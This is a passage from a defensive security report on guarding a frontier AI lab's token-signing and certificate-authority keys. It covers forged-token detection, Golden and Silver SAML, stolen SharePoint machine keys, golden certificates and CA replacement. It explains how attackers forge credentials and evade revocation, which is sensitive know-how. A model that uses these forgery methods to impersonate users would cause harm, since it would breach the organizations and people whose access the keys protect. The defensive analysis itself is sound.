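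The back channel protects an application only if the application refuses tokens that arrive any other way. For access tokens, token introspection, a 2015 IETF standard, lets a service check with the issuer whether a token is still active. This helps against forgery only if the issuer looks for a record of the token rather than only rechecking its signature. Both methods bring back the delay and dependence on a central server that organizations chose stateless tokens to avoid, so they make most sense for a few sensitive applications.

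### Linked identifiers in Microsoft's logs

The Board also recommended that providers link all tokens from one login and show customers the links. In 2023, customers could not see how the intruders' tokens were related, which made the intrusion hard to follow.

Microsoft made such links generally available in July 2025, as announced in *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers* (2025). A session identifier connects the access tokens, refresh tokens and cookies from one login, and a separate identifier distinguishes each token. Both appear in the logs for Entra sign-ins, Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs access Microsoft's cloud data. Microsoft says investigators previously had to combine tables in complicated ways, often with limited accuracy.

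In Microsoft's example, an attacker stole a user's credentials, opened a new session, moved to Graph and created applications there to keep access. The identity provider had issued the tokens used in that attack, so each had an issuance record. The links helped show how far the intruder had gone.

The same identifiers can reveal a forged token if the search starts from activity and looks for the matching sign-in. *Authentication Track Linkable Identifiers* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows a sample query that does this for Graph activity. The query uses a left outer join, which keeps each Graph entry even if no sign-in matches it, so an entry with an empty sign-in column shows a token being used without a record of its issuance. The sample covers one user over four days, so it suits investigating someone already under suspicion. To detect forgeries, the lab would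 have to run a similar query continuously for all users.

The request ID corresponds to a token that Microsoft issued. Another field in the sign-in log, the correlation ID, depends on values that the user's software supplies, and Microsoft warns that its accuracy is not guaranteed. The five logs leave out most of what a frontier lab needs to protect, including storage buckets and applications from other companies, so the lab has to arrange its own logging for those.

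### Hidden markers and retired keys

An identity provider can also mark every genuine token with data that a forger would not know to include. The Board found that some cloud providers use proprietary data this way. It cautions that an attacker might notice and reproduce the data, but considers it useful as an early warning.

A fixed marker, such as an unusual order of claims, is easy to copy from any genuine token. The lab could make a better one with a second secret, $k_{\text{marker}}$, and the keyed hash HMAC:

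$$\text{marker} = \mathrm{HMAC}(k_{\text{marker}},\ \text{token identifier} \,\|\, \text{user} \,\|\, \text{time of issue}).$$

The marker looks random and differs for every token. Someone who has only the signing key cannot compute it, and a marker copied from one token will not be valid in a token for another user or time. The lab's monitoring system, which holds the secret, recomputes the marker for each token that a relying party reports. The check needs no issuance record, so a lost record cannot cause a false alarm.

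The protection depends on keeping the two secrets apart. If both are in the login server's memory, one crash dump can expose them. An intruder who can make the normal issuing program produce a token will also get a correct marker, so the marker is mainly a defense against a copied signing key.

Simpler anomalies can also reveal a forgery. The Board concluded that Microsoft could likely have stopped or detected the 2023 intrusion on its own if it had looked for tokens that did not match how it generated them, such as enterprise tokens signed with a consumer key.

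Retired key identifiers are another easy source of alerts. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest watching for them as a sign of misconfiguration or attempted misuse. Most applications reject a token that carries an unknown key identifier, and the rejection gets lost among other login errors. The lab should collect these rejections centrally and keep its old public keys in the monitoring system so that it can check the tokens' signatures.

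Anyone can put the key name "lab-key-7" in a token header, so the name alone proves little. But if the signature verifies against the old public key and the token's time of issue is a week after the lab stopped using that key, someone must have the private key or access to it. If the time of issue is from when the lab still used the key, the token may just be an old one, or a forger may have backdated it. The issuance records can distinguish these two cases.

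### Counting the HSM's signatures

The number of signatures an HSM makes should equal the number of tokens the identity provider records, plus a few known extras such as health checks. A surplus may mean that an intruder is using the HSM as a signing oracle. Signing with a copied key does not affect the count, because it happens outside the HSM.

The lab's programs renew 14.4 million tokens a day, and its staff add about 100,000. If one signature in 10,000 belongs to a request that timed out before the login server recorded it, the HSM will count about 1,450 more signatures than the server records on an ordinary day. A single forged token would not stand out in that surplus, but the intruder described earlier, who signs a year's worth of hourly tokens for six employees, would be easy to detect because they would add 52,560 signatures.

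Matching signatures one by one is much more sensitive. The signing service can log the digest of every token it sends to the HSM, and the issuance record can include the same digest. To catch an intruder who bypasses the signing service, the HSM itself would have to log digests, and many HSMs do not. The separate key for the weights application avoids this problem because it signs at most 25 tokens a day without review, and a 26th signature would stand out even in a simple count.

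### A thousand false alarms a day

Missing records are far more common than forged tokens. Suppose relying parties accept ten million of the lab's tokens a day, and the lab loses 0.01% of the issuance records because a server restarts or a network connection drops. The number of genuine tokens that appear forged is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1{,}000 \text{ a day}.$$

If an attacker uses ten forged tokens on a day with 1,000 false alarms, about 1% of the alarms will be real. At ten minutes each, checking all 1,010 would take about 168 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for 21 people. Analysts who find nothing day after day will start closing the alarms without reading them.

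The most effective remedy is to apply the test first to the systems that matter most. If the systems that lead to model weights accept 10,000 tokens a day, the same loss rate produces one false alarm a day, which one analyst can investigate properly. The application that manages the weights, which accepts 25 tokens a day, would produce one about every 400 days.

The list of sensitive systems has to include every route to the weights, including the cloud console. An attacker might use a forged token only once, to sign in to the console, and then continue with the temporary credentials the console issues. The list also has to include the systems that administer identities and store the logs.

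For ordinary applications, the lab can wait for a second missing record before raising an alarm. If an employee uses 20 tokens a day, the chance that two or more of their records go missing by accident on a given day is about two in a million, or about one false alarm every 105 days across 5,000 employees. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but a failed server can lose thousands of records in a minute. The rule would also miss a forger who uses only one token per employee.

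The lab can lose fewer issuance records by having the identity provider save each one before it releases the token. A logging failure then stops logins, which some companies will not accept for every application. A less disruptive option is to number the records. If numbers 70,001 to 70,060 are missing, the lab knows it lost 60 records and roughly when. An unmatched token from an hour with no gap in the numbers deserves much more attention.

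### Guidance on forged SAML assertions

Most published advice on this subject followed the forged SAML assertions of 2020. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned administrators of national security systems, the Defense Department and defense contractors that attackers were abusing the trust between organizations' own login servers and cloud services. Okta's *SAML Certificate Security* (2020) passed the advice on to Okta's customers, telling them to search logs for suspicious assertions, attributes that differ from the normal pattern, and unexpected trust relationships in Azure Active Directory. An attacker who adds a trust relationship can make a cloud service accept assertions signed with the attacker's own key. The identity provider did not issue those assertions either, so the matching test also applies to them.

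In an alert the same month, CISA recommended investigating any assertion with no associated login by its user within an hour of its creation. It also described identical times of issue and use as suspicious, because people normally use an assertion a few seconds after the server issues it.

The most direct version of the test comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attackers' methods. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025) looks for logins with a valid signature but none of the expected earlier events on the organization's Windows servers. Three event numbers matter:

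- 4769, a request for a ticket in Kerberos, the Windows login protocol
- 1200, the issuing of a token by AD FS, Microsoft's login server software
- 1202, the checking of a user's credentials by AD FS

MITRE also recommends looking for tokens with abnormal lifetimes, issuers or claims. An organization that has not turned on AD FS auditing will lack events 1200 and 1202 for genuine logins too, so every login will appear to use a forged token.

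There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for any of these rules. The best public evidence is the log comparison that led Microsoft's analysts to suspect forgery in 2023. But they were already investigating an alert from the State Department when they made it, so it is weak evidence of how well an automated version would perform in routine monitoring.

The lab can measure its detection rate without forging a token. A test user can log in normally while the lab withholds the issuance record from the monitoring program, so that the genuine token looks forged. If the lab does this at random times for each sensitive application, it will learn how often the test raises an alarm and how long the analysts take to respond.

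### How long to keep the records

The lab may learn of a theft long after it happened, as Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends logging all access to identity systems and to the private keys in them, and analyzing those logs continuously. Providers should keep the logs for as long as a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. For some especially valuable logs, the Board suggests ten years or more.

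The two-year log retention period should start when the last relying party stops trusting the key. The certificate for Microsoft's stolen key expired on 4 April 2021, so two years from that date would have ended in April 2023, a month before the known start of the intrusion. Relying parties still accepted the key in June 2023, so a period starting when they stopped would have preserved the logs from 2021, when Microsoft suspects the theft took place.

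The lab should keep the records for lab-key-7 until at least 31 January 2029, two years after the last relying party drops the key. At 500 bytes each, 14.5 million issuance records a day come to about six terabytes over the whole period, which is little for a company that stores training data.

The lab needs to keep the use records as long as the issuance records. The Board recommends that cloud providers keep logs of access to customers' data for at least six months by default and supply them at no extra charge. If the lab relied on that default, it could prove two years later that it had issued a particular token, but it could no longer search use records from that time for tokens it had not issued. It should copy the use records for its sensitive systems into its own storage as they arrive.

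## Who holds the key: the hosted provider or the customer

An organization that uses a hosted identity provider leaves the signing key with a company whose equipment it cannot inspect, while one that runs its own is responsible for protecting the key. As a middle option, the provider can hold a separate key for each customer, or the customer can control a key inside an HSM that the provider operates.

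| Arrangement | Who can make the key sign | Who can rotate it | Who sees the logs | What one theft exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's shared key | The provider's signing systems and whoever controls them | The provider | The provider; customers see what it chooses to supply | Every customer the key serves |
| Provider-held key for each customer | The provider's signing systems and whoever controls them | The provider, sometimes at the customer's request | The provider; customers see what it chooses to supply | One customer, or one of its applications |
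| Customer's key in the provider's HSM | The provider's login service and any program the customer authorizes | The customer, though the provider must publish the new public key | The customer sees each use of the key; the provider sees the logins | One customer |
| Self-run identity provider | The customer's login servers and their administrators | The customer | The customer | One customer, at every application that trusts the key |

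The last column assumes that relying parties check key scope and that the thief takes only one key. Customers often control the key in the provider's HSM that encrypts their stored data, but this seems rare for keys that sign login tokens.

Auth0 holds a separate key for each customer, and its *Accessing a Tenant's Private Key* explains that the customer's own administrators cannot view it. Microsoft's arrangement depends on the protocol. For SAML, Entra ID generates separate certificates, according to Microsoft's *Advanced certificate signing options in a SAML token*. Microsoft's *Manage certificates for federated single sign-on* shows administrators how to generate these certificates, choose their expiry dates and renew them, so the customer can rotate the key without ever holding it. For OpenID Connect, Microsoft by default signs many customers' tokens with the same keys and rotates them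 itself.

### The federation keys stolen in 2020

Most of the evidence against customer custody comes from the SolarWinds intrusions. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion, a network management program that usually has high privileges on its customers' networks. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* records that the US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

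Many of the victims ran AD FS and had configured Microsoft's cloud to accept its SAML assertions. According to Weinert (2020), in *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs*, the attackers typically used their administrator access to copy the AD FS signing key, then forged assertions for people who administered the victim's cloud account. Posing as those administrators, they added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail. They could then log in as those applications, so replacing the signing key would not have removed them.

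Three years earlier, *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), from the security company CyberArk, had described this kind of forgery and named it after the "golden ticket," a similar attack on the Windows login system. A thief could take the key by controlling the account that AD FS ran under, without controlling the whole Windows network. In some applications, the forged assertion could name a user who did not exist.

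Reiner also listed the lack of automatic key renewal as an advantage of the attack. AD FS can renew certificates it generated, by default about once a year, but an administrator has to replace any others. AWS refused assertions issued more than five minutes earlier, whatever their expiry date, but a thief with the key could still sign new ones.

The attackers did not always get in through SolarWinds. CISA was also investigating cases that may have begun with guessed passwords or poorly protected administrator credentials. In the same month, NSA reported that attackers had exploited a flaw in VMware's identity products to forge assertions. A self-run identity provider is exposed to weaknesses throughout the network around it, and few organizations can defend a whole network against a foreign intelligence service.

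In some cases the attackers configured Azure AD to trust a key of their own instead of using the victim's. They gave the new trust relationship a name that an administrator might overlook, such as FED_SERVERO1, with a letter O in place of the zero in the real FED_SERVER01. Weinert suggests they may have added their own key because an HSM kept them from copying the victim's. If this guess is correct, the HSM protected the key and the attackers still got in. An organization therefore has to guard the list of keys that its applications trust as carefully as its own signing key.

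The number of keys the attackers stole is unclear. Mascellino writes that they forged assertions at thousands of organizations, but in their draft guidance Galluzzo and Regenscheid use "thousands" for organizations compromised in any way. Weinert reports signs of forgery in only some of the affected tenants, so the attackers probably stole far fewer than thousands of keys. An exact count is unlikely because Microsoft generally kept the relevant logs for 30 days and never recorded complete tokens.

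The technique reappeared in March 2023, when a group called Peach Sandstorm used it in another intrusion, according to a news report reposted by Vulners.

### Keys that customers brought to the cloud

Moving to a hosted provider removes this risk only if the customer stops handling private keys. Entra ID lets an administrator upload a certificate and private key generated elsewhere and use them to sign SAML assertions for an application. Some companies do this because their general policy requires certificates from an approved authority.

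When a customer generates a signing key and imports it into Entra ID, a copy remains where the key was made, and there may be others in places it passed through. Petri's *Silver SAML* describes staff sending key files by email, Teams or Slack. Semperis (2024) showed that an attacker who finds one of these copies can forge assertions for the application, even if the copy in Entra ID is safe, and named the technique Silver SAML.

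In Semperis' *Don't Fall Victim to Silver SAML*, Eric Woodruff explains why the general policy suits SAML signing poorly. A company uses an approved authority for its web servers so that many clients can recognize the certificate and check whether the authority has revoked it. A SAML application trusts one particular certificate because an administrator configured it to. Revoking a stolen certificate doesn't help, since someone still has to replace it by hand. Woodruff recommends using the certificate that Entra ID generates, because nobody can export its private key.

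Semperis rates Silver SAML as a moderate risk in general, and a severe one if the application is critical to the business. SecurityBrief UK reported no known attacks at the time of publication. That is limited reassurance, because forgeries leave few traces and Woodruff says Entra ID lacks some of the audit records needed to detect vulnerable configurations precisely. Silver SAML is a much narrower problem than Golden SAML because the customer can eliminate it by changing a setting, and a stolen key gives access only to the applications that use that certificate.

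Customers who run their own identity provider can follow the same principle. Internet2's *Handling the IdP Signing Key*, written for research and education networks, advises generating the private key on the server that will use it. Otherwise, every system that handles the key on its way there has to be at least as secure as that server.

### SharePoint keys that outlived the patch

SharePoint Server, the version of Microsoft's file-sharing system that customers run themselves, also keeps signing keys on the customer's server, though it is not an identity provider. In July 2025, attackers stole these keys from hundreds of organizations.

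A SharePoint page sends some of its working data to the user's browser, which later returns it. The server signs this data with a secret called a machine key and accepts any returned data with a valid signature. Someone who has the key can run commands on the server without logging in, by signing data that triggers them.

Microsoft had released fixes on 8 July for the flaws used in the first large attacks, but many customers had not installed them. On 18 July the security company Eye Security investigated an alert from a customer's server and found a malicious page whose only function was to disclose the machine keys. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) reports that a scan of over 23,000 servers found more than 400 compromised. The true number may be higher, because the scan looked for one particular file and the attackers could steal the keys without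 leaving it behind.

Installing the SharePoint update closed the flaw but did not change the keys, so an attacker who had already stolen them could return to a patched server. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore called it critical to rotate them. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told organizations to rotate the keys, install the update and rotate the keys again. The first rotation shuts out anyone who already has a key, and the second shuts out anyone who steals the new key before the update is installed.

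ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint attackers are stealing the keys* describes CISA's warning a year later, in July 2026, that attackers were exploiting four more flaws in SharePoint Server and had again stolen machine keys. This time CISA advised organizations to find and remove traces of the intruder before rotating the keys. In the same month, Microsoft fixed a flaw in AD FS that attackers were already using, so organizations that ran their own login servers also had an urgent update to install.

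The US vulnerability database listed as affected only the SharePoint versions that customers run themselves, and did not mention SharePoint Online, Microsoft's hosted version. This is weak evidence that the hosted service is safer, because a provider can fix many flaws in its own systems without publishing anything. The better argument for hosting is that a provider can patch its servers and replace their keys without waiting for thousands of customers, some of whom will take months to act or never do so.

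### The case for distrusting the provider

A hosted provider's signing key is a far more valuable target than one customer's key, since stealing it can affect all the provider's customers. The Microsoft key stolen before 2023 could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

Suppose 10,000 organizations each run their own identity provider, and each has a 1% chance a year of having its signing key stolen. On average, 100 of them are affected each year. If they all move to a hosted provider with one shared key and a 0.1% chance a year of having it stolen, the average falls to 10. But that average now reflects a single theft about once in a thousand years, which would let the thief impersonate the users of all 10,000 organizations.

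For a government, that outcome may be worse than a steady run of smaller thefts, because it could affect most of the country's important agencies and companies. For a single customer, the hosted provider is still ten times safer on these numbers. The customer should compare the provider's chance of losing the key with its own, regardless of how many others a theft would affect.

Concentration also affects individual customers by attracting better attackers. A regional bakery that uses a global identity provider could suffer from an attack on a foreign ministry that uses the same one. A frontier AI lab has less reason to worry about this, since its model weights would attract the same attackers wherever it kept its key. It mainly needs to judge whether its own staff can protect a key better than the provider can. Nobody publishes good figures for either side, so the 1% and 0.1% above are only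 illustrations.

The customer also has to take much of the provider's security on trust. Okta told customers in December 2020 that it had built secure cloud infrastructure to protect their SAML certificates, and Microsoft has published much more about its HSMs and confidential computing since 2024. But a customer can't verify these statements by inspection, as it could with its own server room. Even if it knows that its administrators can't view the key, as at Auth0, it can't infer from this which of the provider's employees or programs can use the key to sign a token.

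After a theft, the customer depends on the provider to admit what happened. Microsoft took six months to correct its public explanation of the 2023 theft. It also faced criticism over the AD FS weakness. ProPublica reports that a Microsoft engineer, Andrew Harris, discovered the weakness in 2016 and repeatedly tried to persuade the company to address it. ProPublica's longer account says his temporary solution would have required customers to turn off single sign-on. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, months before the SolarWinds intrusions became public. SC Media's *Vulnerability in SolarWinds hack dismissed by Microsoft* says Microsoft did not challenge the findings.

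Microsoft's position is defensible. Reiner also considered Golden SAML an attack technique, not a vulnerability, because the attacker must already have broken into the login server. Still, customers who understood the danger could have guarded those servers more closely. The episode is a poor argument for self-hosting, since the victims held their own keys and still depended on a vendor to tell them about the risk.

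### Government advice

According to Semperis, the US agency CISA encouraged organizations after 2020 that combined their own login servers with cloud services to move SAML authentication to a cloud identity system such as Entra ID. Weinert also recommended relying less on local login servers where possible, and considering an HSM for the signing key.

The newer federal guidance is more neutral. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that no single architecture suits every agency. In their example for hosted software, the provider is responsible for HSMs and token signing, while the customer sets access policies and configures multifactor authentication. Pogorelec describes a similar division in the final version. According to the draft, agencies don't always have the visibility they need into the services they buy, and providers should be open about their technology, its architecture and the data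 it generates.

A customer can write parts of this guidance into a contract. Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services* notes that commercial contracts often require reasonable security measures, and that the parties often look to NIST to decide what is reasonable. Before agreeing to a contract, a lab could ask the provider who can use the key to sign tokens outside a normal login, where copies of the key are, and whether the lab can demand immediate rotation. It should also ask for a deadline for the provider to report a suspected theft, even if the investigation is incomplete.

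### Why a customer's own key often does not help

Cloud providers commonly let customers control the key that encrypts their stored data. That key usually doesn't affect who can sign a token, and it offers little protection against forged ones. The storage service checks a user's credentials and permissions, decrypts the requested file with the customer's key, and sends back the readable contents, so a forger whose token passes those checks also receives the decrypted file.

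The encryption key protects against someone who steals the disks or otherwise copies the encrypted files. The customer can also disable the key in an emergency, which stops the forger but also stops all legitimate users.

A provider could encrypt each customer's signing key under a key that the customer controls. The customer could then prevent new signatures by disabling its key, once the provider's servers had discarded any decrypted copies of the signing key from memory. But the provider's software has to decrypt the signing key to use it, and that software controls what is signed while the service is running.

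Putting the signing key in the customer's own HSM has a similar weakness, because an intruder who controls the provider's login service can have the HSM sign forged tokens. The arrangement does prevent anyone at the provider from copying the key, and it lets the customer count signatures and cut off access. But it also makes every login depend on the customer's HSM and the connection to it.

To control what the key signs, the customer would have to run a signing service like the one described earlier, which is the most sensitive part of an identity provider. This may be worthwhile for a large lab, but it brings back the risks that AD FS customers faced in 2020. A lab that runs its own signing service should put it on a network that ordinary administrators cannot reach.

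Holding its own signing key would not fully protect a lab if the cloud company that stores its model weights also runs the relying party, the software that decides which tokens to accept. An attacker with enough control over that software, or over the lab's cloud settings, could make it accept tokens signed with a different key.

### A second proof under separate control

For its most sensitive services, the lab can avoid relying entirely on either side by requiring both the hosted provider's token and a second proof from a system that the lab runs itself, with its own keys and administrators. An attacker who steals the provider's signing key or breaks into the lab's system would still need the other proof.

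For an engineer who wants to read model weights, the second proof could use the separately registered security key described earlier. The steps would be:

1. She presents the hosted provider's token to a small access service that the lab runs.
2. The service creates a random challenge tied to her request, including the file and the machine that will receive it.
3. She signs the challenge with her security key, which the service registered when she collected it in person.
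4. The service confirms that the token and the hardware key belong to the same employee, then approves that one request.

The last check is easy to overlook. If the service accepted any employee's hardware key with any valid token, an attacker could forge a token for a senior engineer and use it with a device stolen from an intern.

An attacker may also try to bypass the access service and read the storage bucket through the cloud console. The lab can protect against this by encrypting the weights before uploading them and keeping the decryption key outside the cloud provider. The lab's access service releases the key only after both checks, so a forged token used at the console gets the attacker only an encrypted file. This is a much better use of a customer-held encryption key than letting the storage service decrypt files for anyone with a valid token.

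The machines that run the model need the decrypted weights, and an attacker with a forged administrator token might be able to change the software on one of them. The access service should therefore check an attestation of the software a machine is running before releasing the decryption key to it. For training jobs and AI agents, the second proof can be a certificate from the lab's own certificate authority that identifies the machine. That authority's key must then have different administrators from the hosted login system.

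If the provider has a 0.1% chance of having its signing key stolen in a year and the lab's system has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of both is one in 100,000, assuming the two are independent. Often they aren't. For example, if the administrators of the lab's access service log in through the hosted provider, an attacker with a forged token can change the service's rules, and the second proof adds almost nothing. If one in ten thieves of the provider's key could find a connection like this, the risk would rise to about one in 10,000.

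The lab should also look for these connections in the systems around the access service. A forger might enter the code repository and alter the service's next update, or ask the help desk to register a replacement hardware key. Updates and replacement keys should both need approval from people who have proved their identity without the hosted provider, for example by appearing in person.

Requiring two systems also lets an outage in either one stop the work. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, engineers lose access to the weights for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. That is tolerable for the roughly twenty people a day who use the weights application, but it would be much harder to justify for every employee's email.

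## Enterprise certificate authority keys

If the lab uses its own certificate authority (CA) to identify training jobs and AI agents, the CA's private key needs as much protection as the key that signs login tokens. A CA signs certificates, each of which binds a public key to a name. Anyone who holds the CA's private key can log in under any name to every system that accepts its certificates.

To get a certificate, an engineer's laptop generates a key pair and sends the public key to the authority. The authority confirms the engineer's identity and signs a certificate containing her name, her public key, a serial number and an expiry date. At login, the laptop presents the certificate and signs a fresh challenge with its private key. Unlike a bearer token, the certificate is therefore useless to a thief who copies nothing else. A forger who has the authority's key can still log in by generating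 a new key pair and putting its public key in the forged certificate.

### Where certificates work as logins

Many companies run Active Directory, Microsoft's login system for office networks, and use Active Directory Certificate Services as their certificate authority. Domain controllers, the servers that check logins, accept certificates from any authority on a list called the NTAuth store. Installing a Windows authority normally adds it to this list. A company that wanted certificates only for its internal websites may therefore have given whoever holds the authority's key a second way to log in as anyone.

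Cloud services have similar lists. Entra ID lets a company upload its authority's certificate so that staff can log in with certificates directly. AWS has a service that gives a program temporary credentials in exchange for a certificate from the customer's authority. If those credentials can read the bucket of model weights, a thief with the authority's key can read it too, however well the lab protects lab-key-7.

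Each SSH server keeps a file of the certificate authorities it trusts, and a certificate lists the accounts its holder may use. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, uses much shorter lifetimes. Its usual server software, SPIRE, checks a program's machine and process, issues it a certificate, and renews the certificate automatically.

| System | Where it lists trusted authorities | Usual life of an authority key |
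|---|---|---|
| Windows domain | The NTAuth store | 5 to 10 years or more |
| Cloud login | The customer's cloud settings | Often years |
| SSH | A file on each server | No expiry date |
| SPIFFE, with SPIRE | A list that SPIRE sends to each program | 24 hours by default |

### The golden certificate

In *Certified Pre-Owned*, Schroeder and Christensen (2021) gave the first full account of forging Windows login certificates. They showed that someone with administrator access to the certificate authority's server could copy its private key, unless hardware protected it, and use the key to sign a certificate for any active user or computer. They called these forgeries golden certificates.

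A golden certificate can last far longer than a forged token. A Windows authority's own certificate lasts five years by default, and companies often extend that to ten or more. If a theft happens at a random moment, the lab replaces a token-signing key on a 90-day rotation 45 days later on average, and a five-year authority key about 913 days later. The second delay may be even longer, because administrators can renew an authority's certificate without changing its key.

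Someone who steals an enterprise certificate authority's key can impersonate every enabled account in the Active Directory forest, a group of Windows domains that share one directory. Some companies let one authority serve several forests, and its key works in all of them. The domain controller looks up the account at each login, so disabling an employee's account stops new logins with certificates forged in her name, though it may not stop a forged identity token.

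Forged certificates are also harder to notice than forged tokens. An attacker who forges a token bypasses the identity provider, but one who forges a certificate presents it to the domain controller or Entra ID, which accepts it, records a login and issues a genuine ticket or token. A program that matches tokens to logins will find both records and raise no alarm. The missing record is the certificate's entry in the authority's database of issued certificates.

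### Why revocation fails

An authority revokes a genuine certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list that relying parties download. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that the certificate doesn't change, so the list entry is the only record that relying parties should reject it. The administrator doesn't know which serial number to add for a forged certificate.

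Schroeder and Christensen write that forged certificates cannot be revoked. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written jointly with CISA, NSA and agencies in three other countries, treats them as valid until revoked. The first description is more accurate in practice. If the lab captures a forged certificate, it can add the serial number to the revocation list, but the forger can sign another certificate with a new number within a second.

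The forger can also interfere with the revocation check, because a relying party often finds the revocation list, or a server that reports certificates' status, through an address in the certificate. *SSL CA compromise in the wild* (McCutchen, 2011), written after a break-in at a public authority that year, points out that online status checks rely on those addresses being correct and were not designed to resist someone who can sign arbitrary data.

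### What strong certificate mapping stops

In 2025 Microsoft began enforcing strong certificate mapping, a stricter way for domain controllers to match a certificate to an account. The earlier method relied on names, and Microsoft's *KB5014754* describes how attackers could exploit it. For example, the check ignored the dollar sign at the end of a computer account's name, so an attacker could use one account's genuine certificate to log in as another.

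Since May 2022, updated Windows certificate authorities have by default written the account's security identifier (SID), which is unique to that account, into most certificates. The domain controller refuses the login if the SID in the certificate differs from the account's. Administrators can instead manually link an account to a particular certificate or key. Microsoft had planned to enforce the new rules in 2023, but postponed default enforcement to 11 February 2025 and let customers opt out until 9 September that year.

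The change works well against genuine certificates with misleading names. *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches, Oh My!* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2022) tests it against a dangerous setting that lets anyone requesting a certificate choose the name in it. The authority still adds the requester's own SID, so the domain controller detects the mismatch. But the change doesn't protect certificate templates that let the requester supply all the identifying details, including the SID.

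Checking the SID in a certificate does almost nothing against a stolen authority key, because ordinary users can look up SIDs and the thief can write the right one into a forged certificate. By Microsoft's description, linking an account to a hash of its owner's public key doesn't stop the thief either. The thief lacks the matching private key and has to use a different key pair, but a domain controller that finds no link for that key goes on to check the SID, and the forged certificate passes.

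Authorities from other vendors might not add the SID, so their customers have to ask the vendor for it or link accounts by hand. An exception meant for government systems permits matching by name under extra conditions, but Microsoft advises against using it without a strong need.

### Replacing a compromised authority

Microsoft's *Securing PKI* sorts attacks on a certificate authority into four categories. In two of them, the attacker has copied the key or can make an HSM sign arbitrary requests with it. The lab must then stop trusting the authority, which also invalidates every genuine certificate it signed. In another, the attacker has only misused the normal issuing system, which recorded every certificate, so revoking the recorded certificates is enough. The remaining category covers other attacks, such as blocking new certificates or stealing an HSM without the credentials to use it.

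For an issuing authority below an uncompromised root, a safe order would be:

1. Remove the intruder and create a new authority, with a new key, on clean equipment.
2. Add the new authority to every trust list.
3. Reissue certificates, starting with the domain controllers, which need certificates of their own before they can accept anyone else's.
4. Delete the old authority from the trust lists, mark it as untrusted on every computer, and have the root revoke it.
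5. End the sessions and cancel the tickets, accounts and certificates that the forger obtained. Passwords may need changing too, since a Windows certificate login can reveal the account's password hash.
6. Confirm that each login system refuses a test certificate signed with the old key.

Revoking the old authority is not enough on its own, because an offline root may publish a revocation list only every six months, and computers can use a saved copy until it expires. Deleting the authority from the trust lists takes effect much sooner.

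The forger can keep logging in until step 4. For systems that lead to model weights, the lab should therefore do step 4 first and accept an outage. For other systems, the delay depends mostly on manual work. Reissuing certificates to 5,000 employees and 200,000 programs at 50 a second takes 68 minutes. If 300 network devices need new certificates by hand, at 20 minutes each, that adds 100 hours of work.

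Before an emergency, the lab needs a list of everything that depends on the authority. Microsoft warns that the authority's database may be incomplete, because administrators can delete entries or configure high-volume certificates to leave no record. Microsoft also recommends practicing the response in a test environment.

If a thief has the root's key, no higher authority can revoke the root certificate. The lab then has to replace the root on every device and reissue every certificate under it.

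### Limiting what one authority key can do

The root is usually kept disconnected from all networks and used only to certify issuing authorities. Schroeder and Christensen report that many organizations instead use a single authority for everything, a design Microsoft advises against for any production system.

An issuing authority's certificate can also be valid for a much shorter time. It must outlast the certificates it signs, so if staff certificates last 90 days and the lab replaces the issuing key every 90 days, the authority's certificate must last 180 days. Someone who steals the key on its first day can then use it for at most 180 days instead of five years. SPIRE can replace its key daily because its certificates last only an hour by default. As with token-signing keys, replacing keys often does little against an intruder who keeps access and steals each new one.

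The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping authority keys in a hardware security module (HSM), which stops attackers from copying the keys but not from misusing them. MITRE's *Steal or Forge Authentication Certificates* (2022) includes attackers who control the mechanisms protecting a key but do not have the key itself. The authority's server therefore needs the same protection as a domain controller. Schroeder and Christensen found that many organizations did not protect it that well.

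An authority key usually needs a backup, though a token-signing key may not. If the authority loses its key, it can't sign new revocation lists, and logins can start to fail when the last list expires. The lab should encrypt the backup and let only a few administrators reach it. To detect theft, it should not rely on Windows event 4876, which records authority backups, because the event doesn't appear when someone exports only the key and its certificate, which are all a thief needs. The separate CAPI2 log, which administrators must turn on, records access to the key as event 70.

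Microsoft's *Managing Public Key Infrastructure in the Enterprise* advises constraining issuing authorities to limit the damage from a compromise. The root can restrict the kinds of certificate an issuing authority may sign by listing them in that authority's certificate. This matters for appliances that inspect encrypted web traffic, which need an authority key to impersonate websites. Several vendors' instructions give the appliance an unrestricted key, which can also sign login certificates. Limiting the authority to website certificates prevents this.

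Name constraints limit an authority to issuing certificates for certain names, such as those of the lab's test network. They apply to the certificate's standard name fields, so they would not restrict a SID, which is stored in a separate field. For Windows logins, forbidding the authority to sign any login certificates is safer.

Each login system should also trust only the authorities it needs. Until 2025, a domain controller could accept a certificate from an authority outside the NTAuth store if the authority was trusted for some other purpose and the account was linked to the certificate's key identifier. Microsoft (2025) began recording such logins in April, blocked them by default from July, and removed the opt-out in October. This restriction contains a stolen authority key better than strong mapping does, but only if the store lists few authorities. Schroeder and Christensen suggest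 emptying the store if nobody logs in with certificates.

SSH needs separate authorities because OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, doesn't support chains of authorities. An offline root therefore cannot certify a short-lived issuing key. The lab can instead give the servers that hold model weights their own authority and have a program update the trust file on every server when a key changes.

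### Checking certificates against the issuance database

In 2021, Schroeder and Christensen knew of no way to detect the use of certificates forged with a stolen certificate authority key. One promising approach is to compare every certificate a login system accepts with the authority's records.

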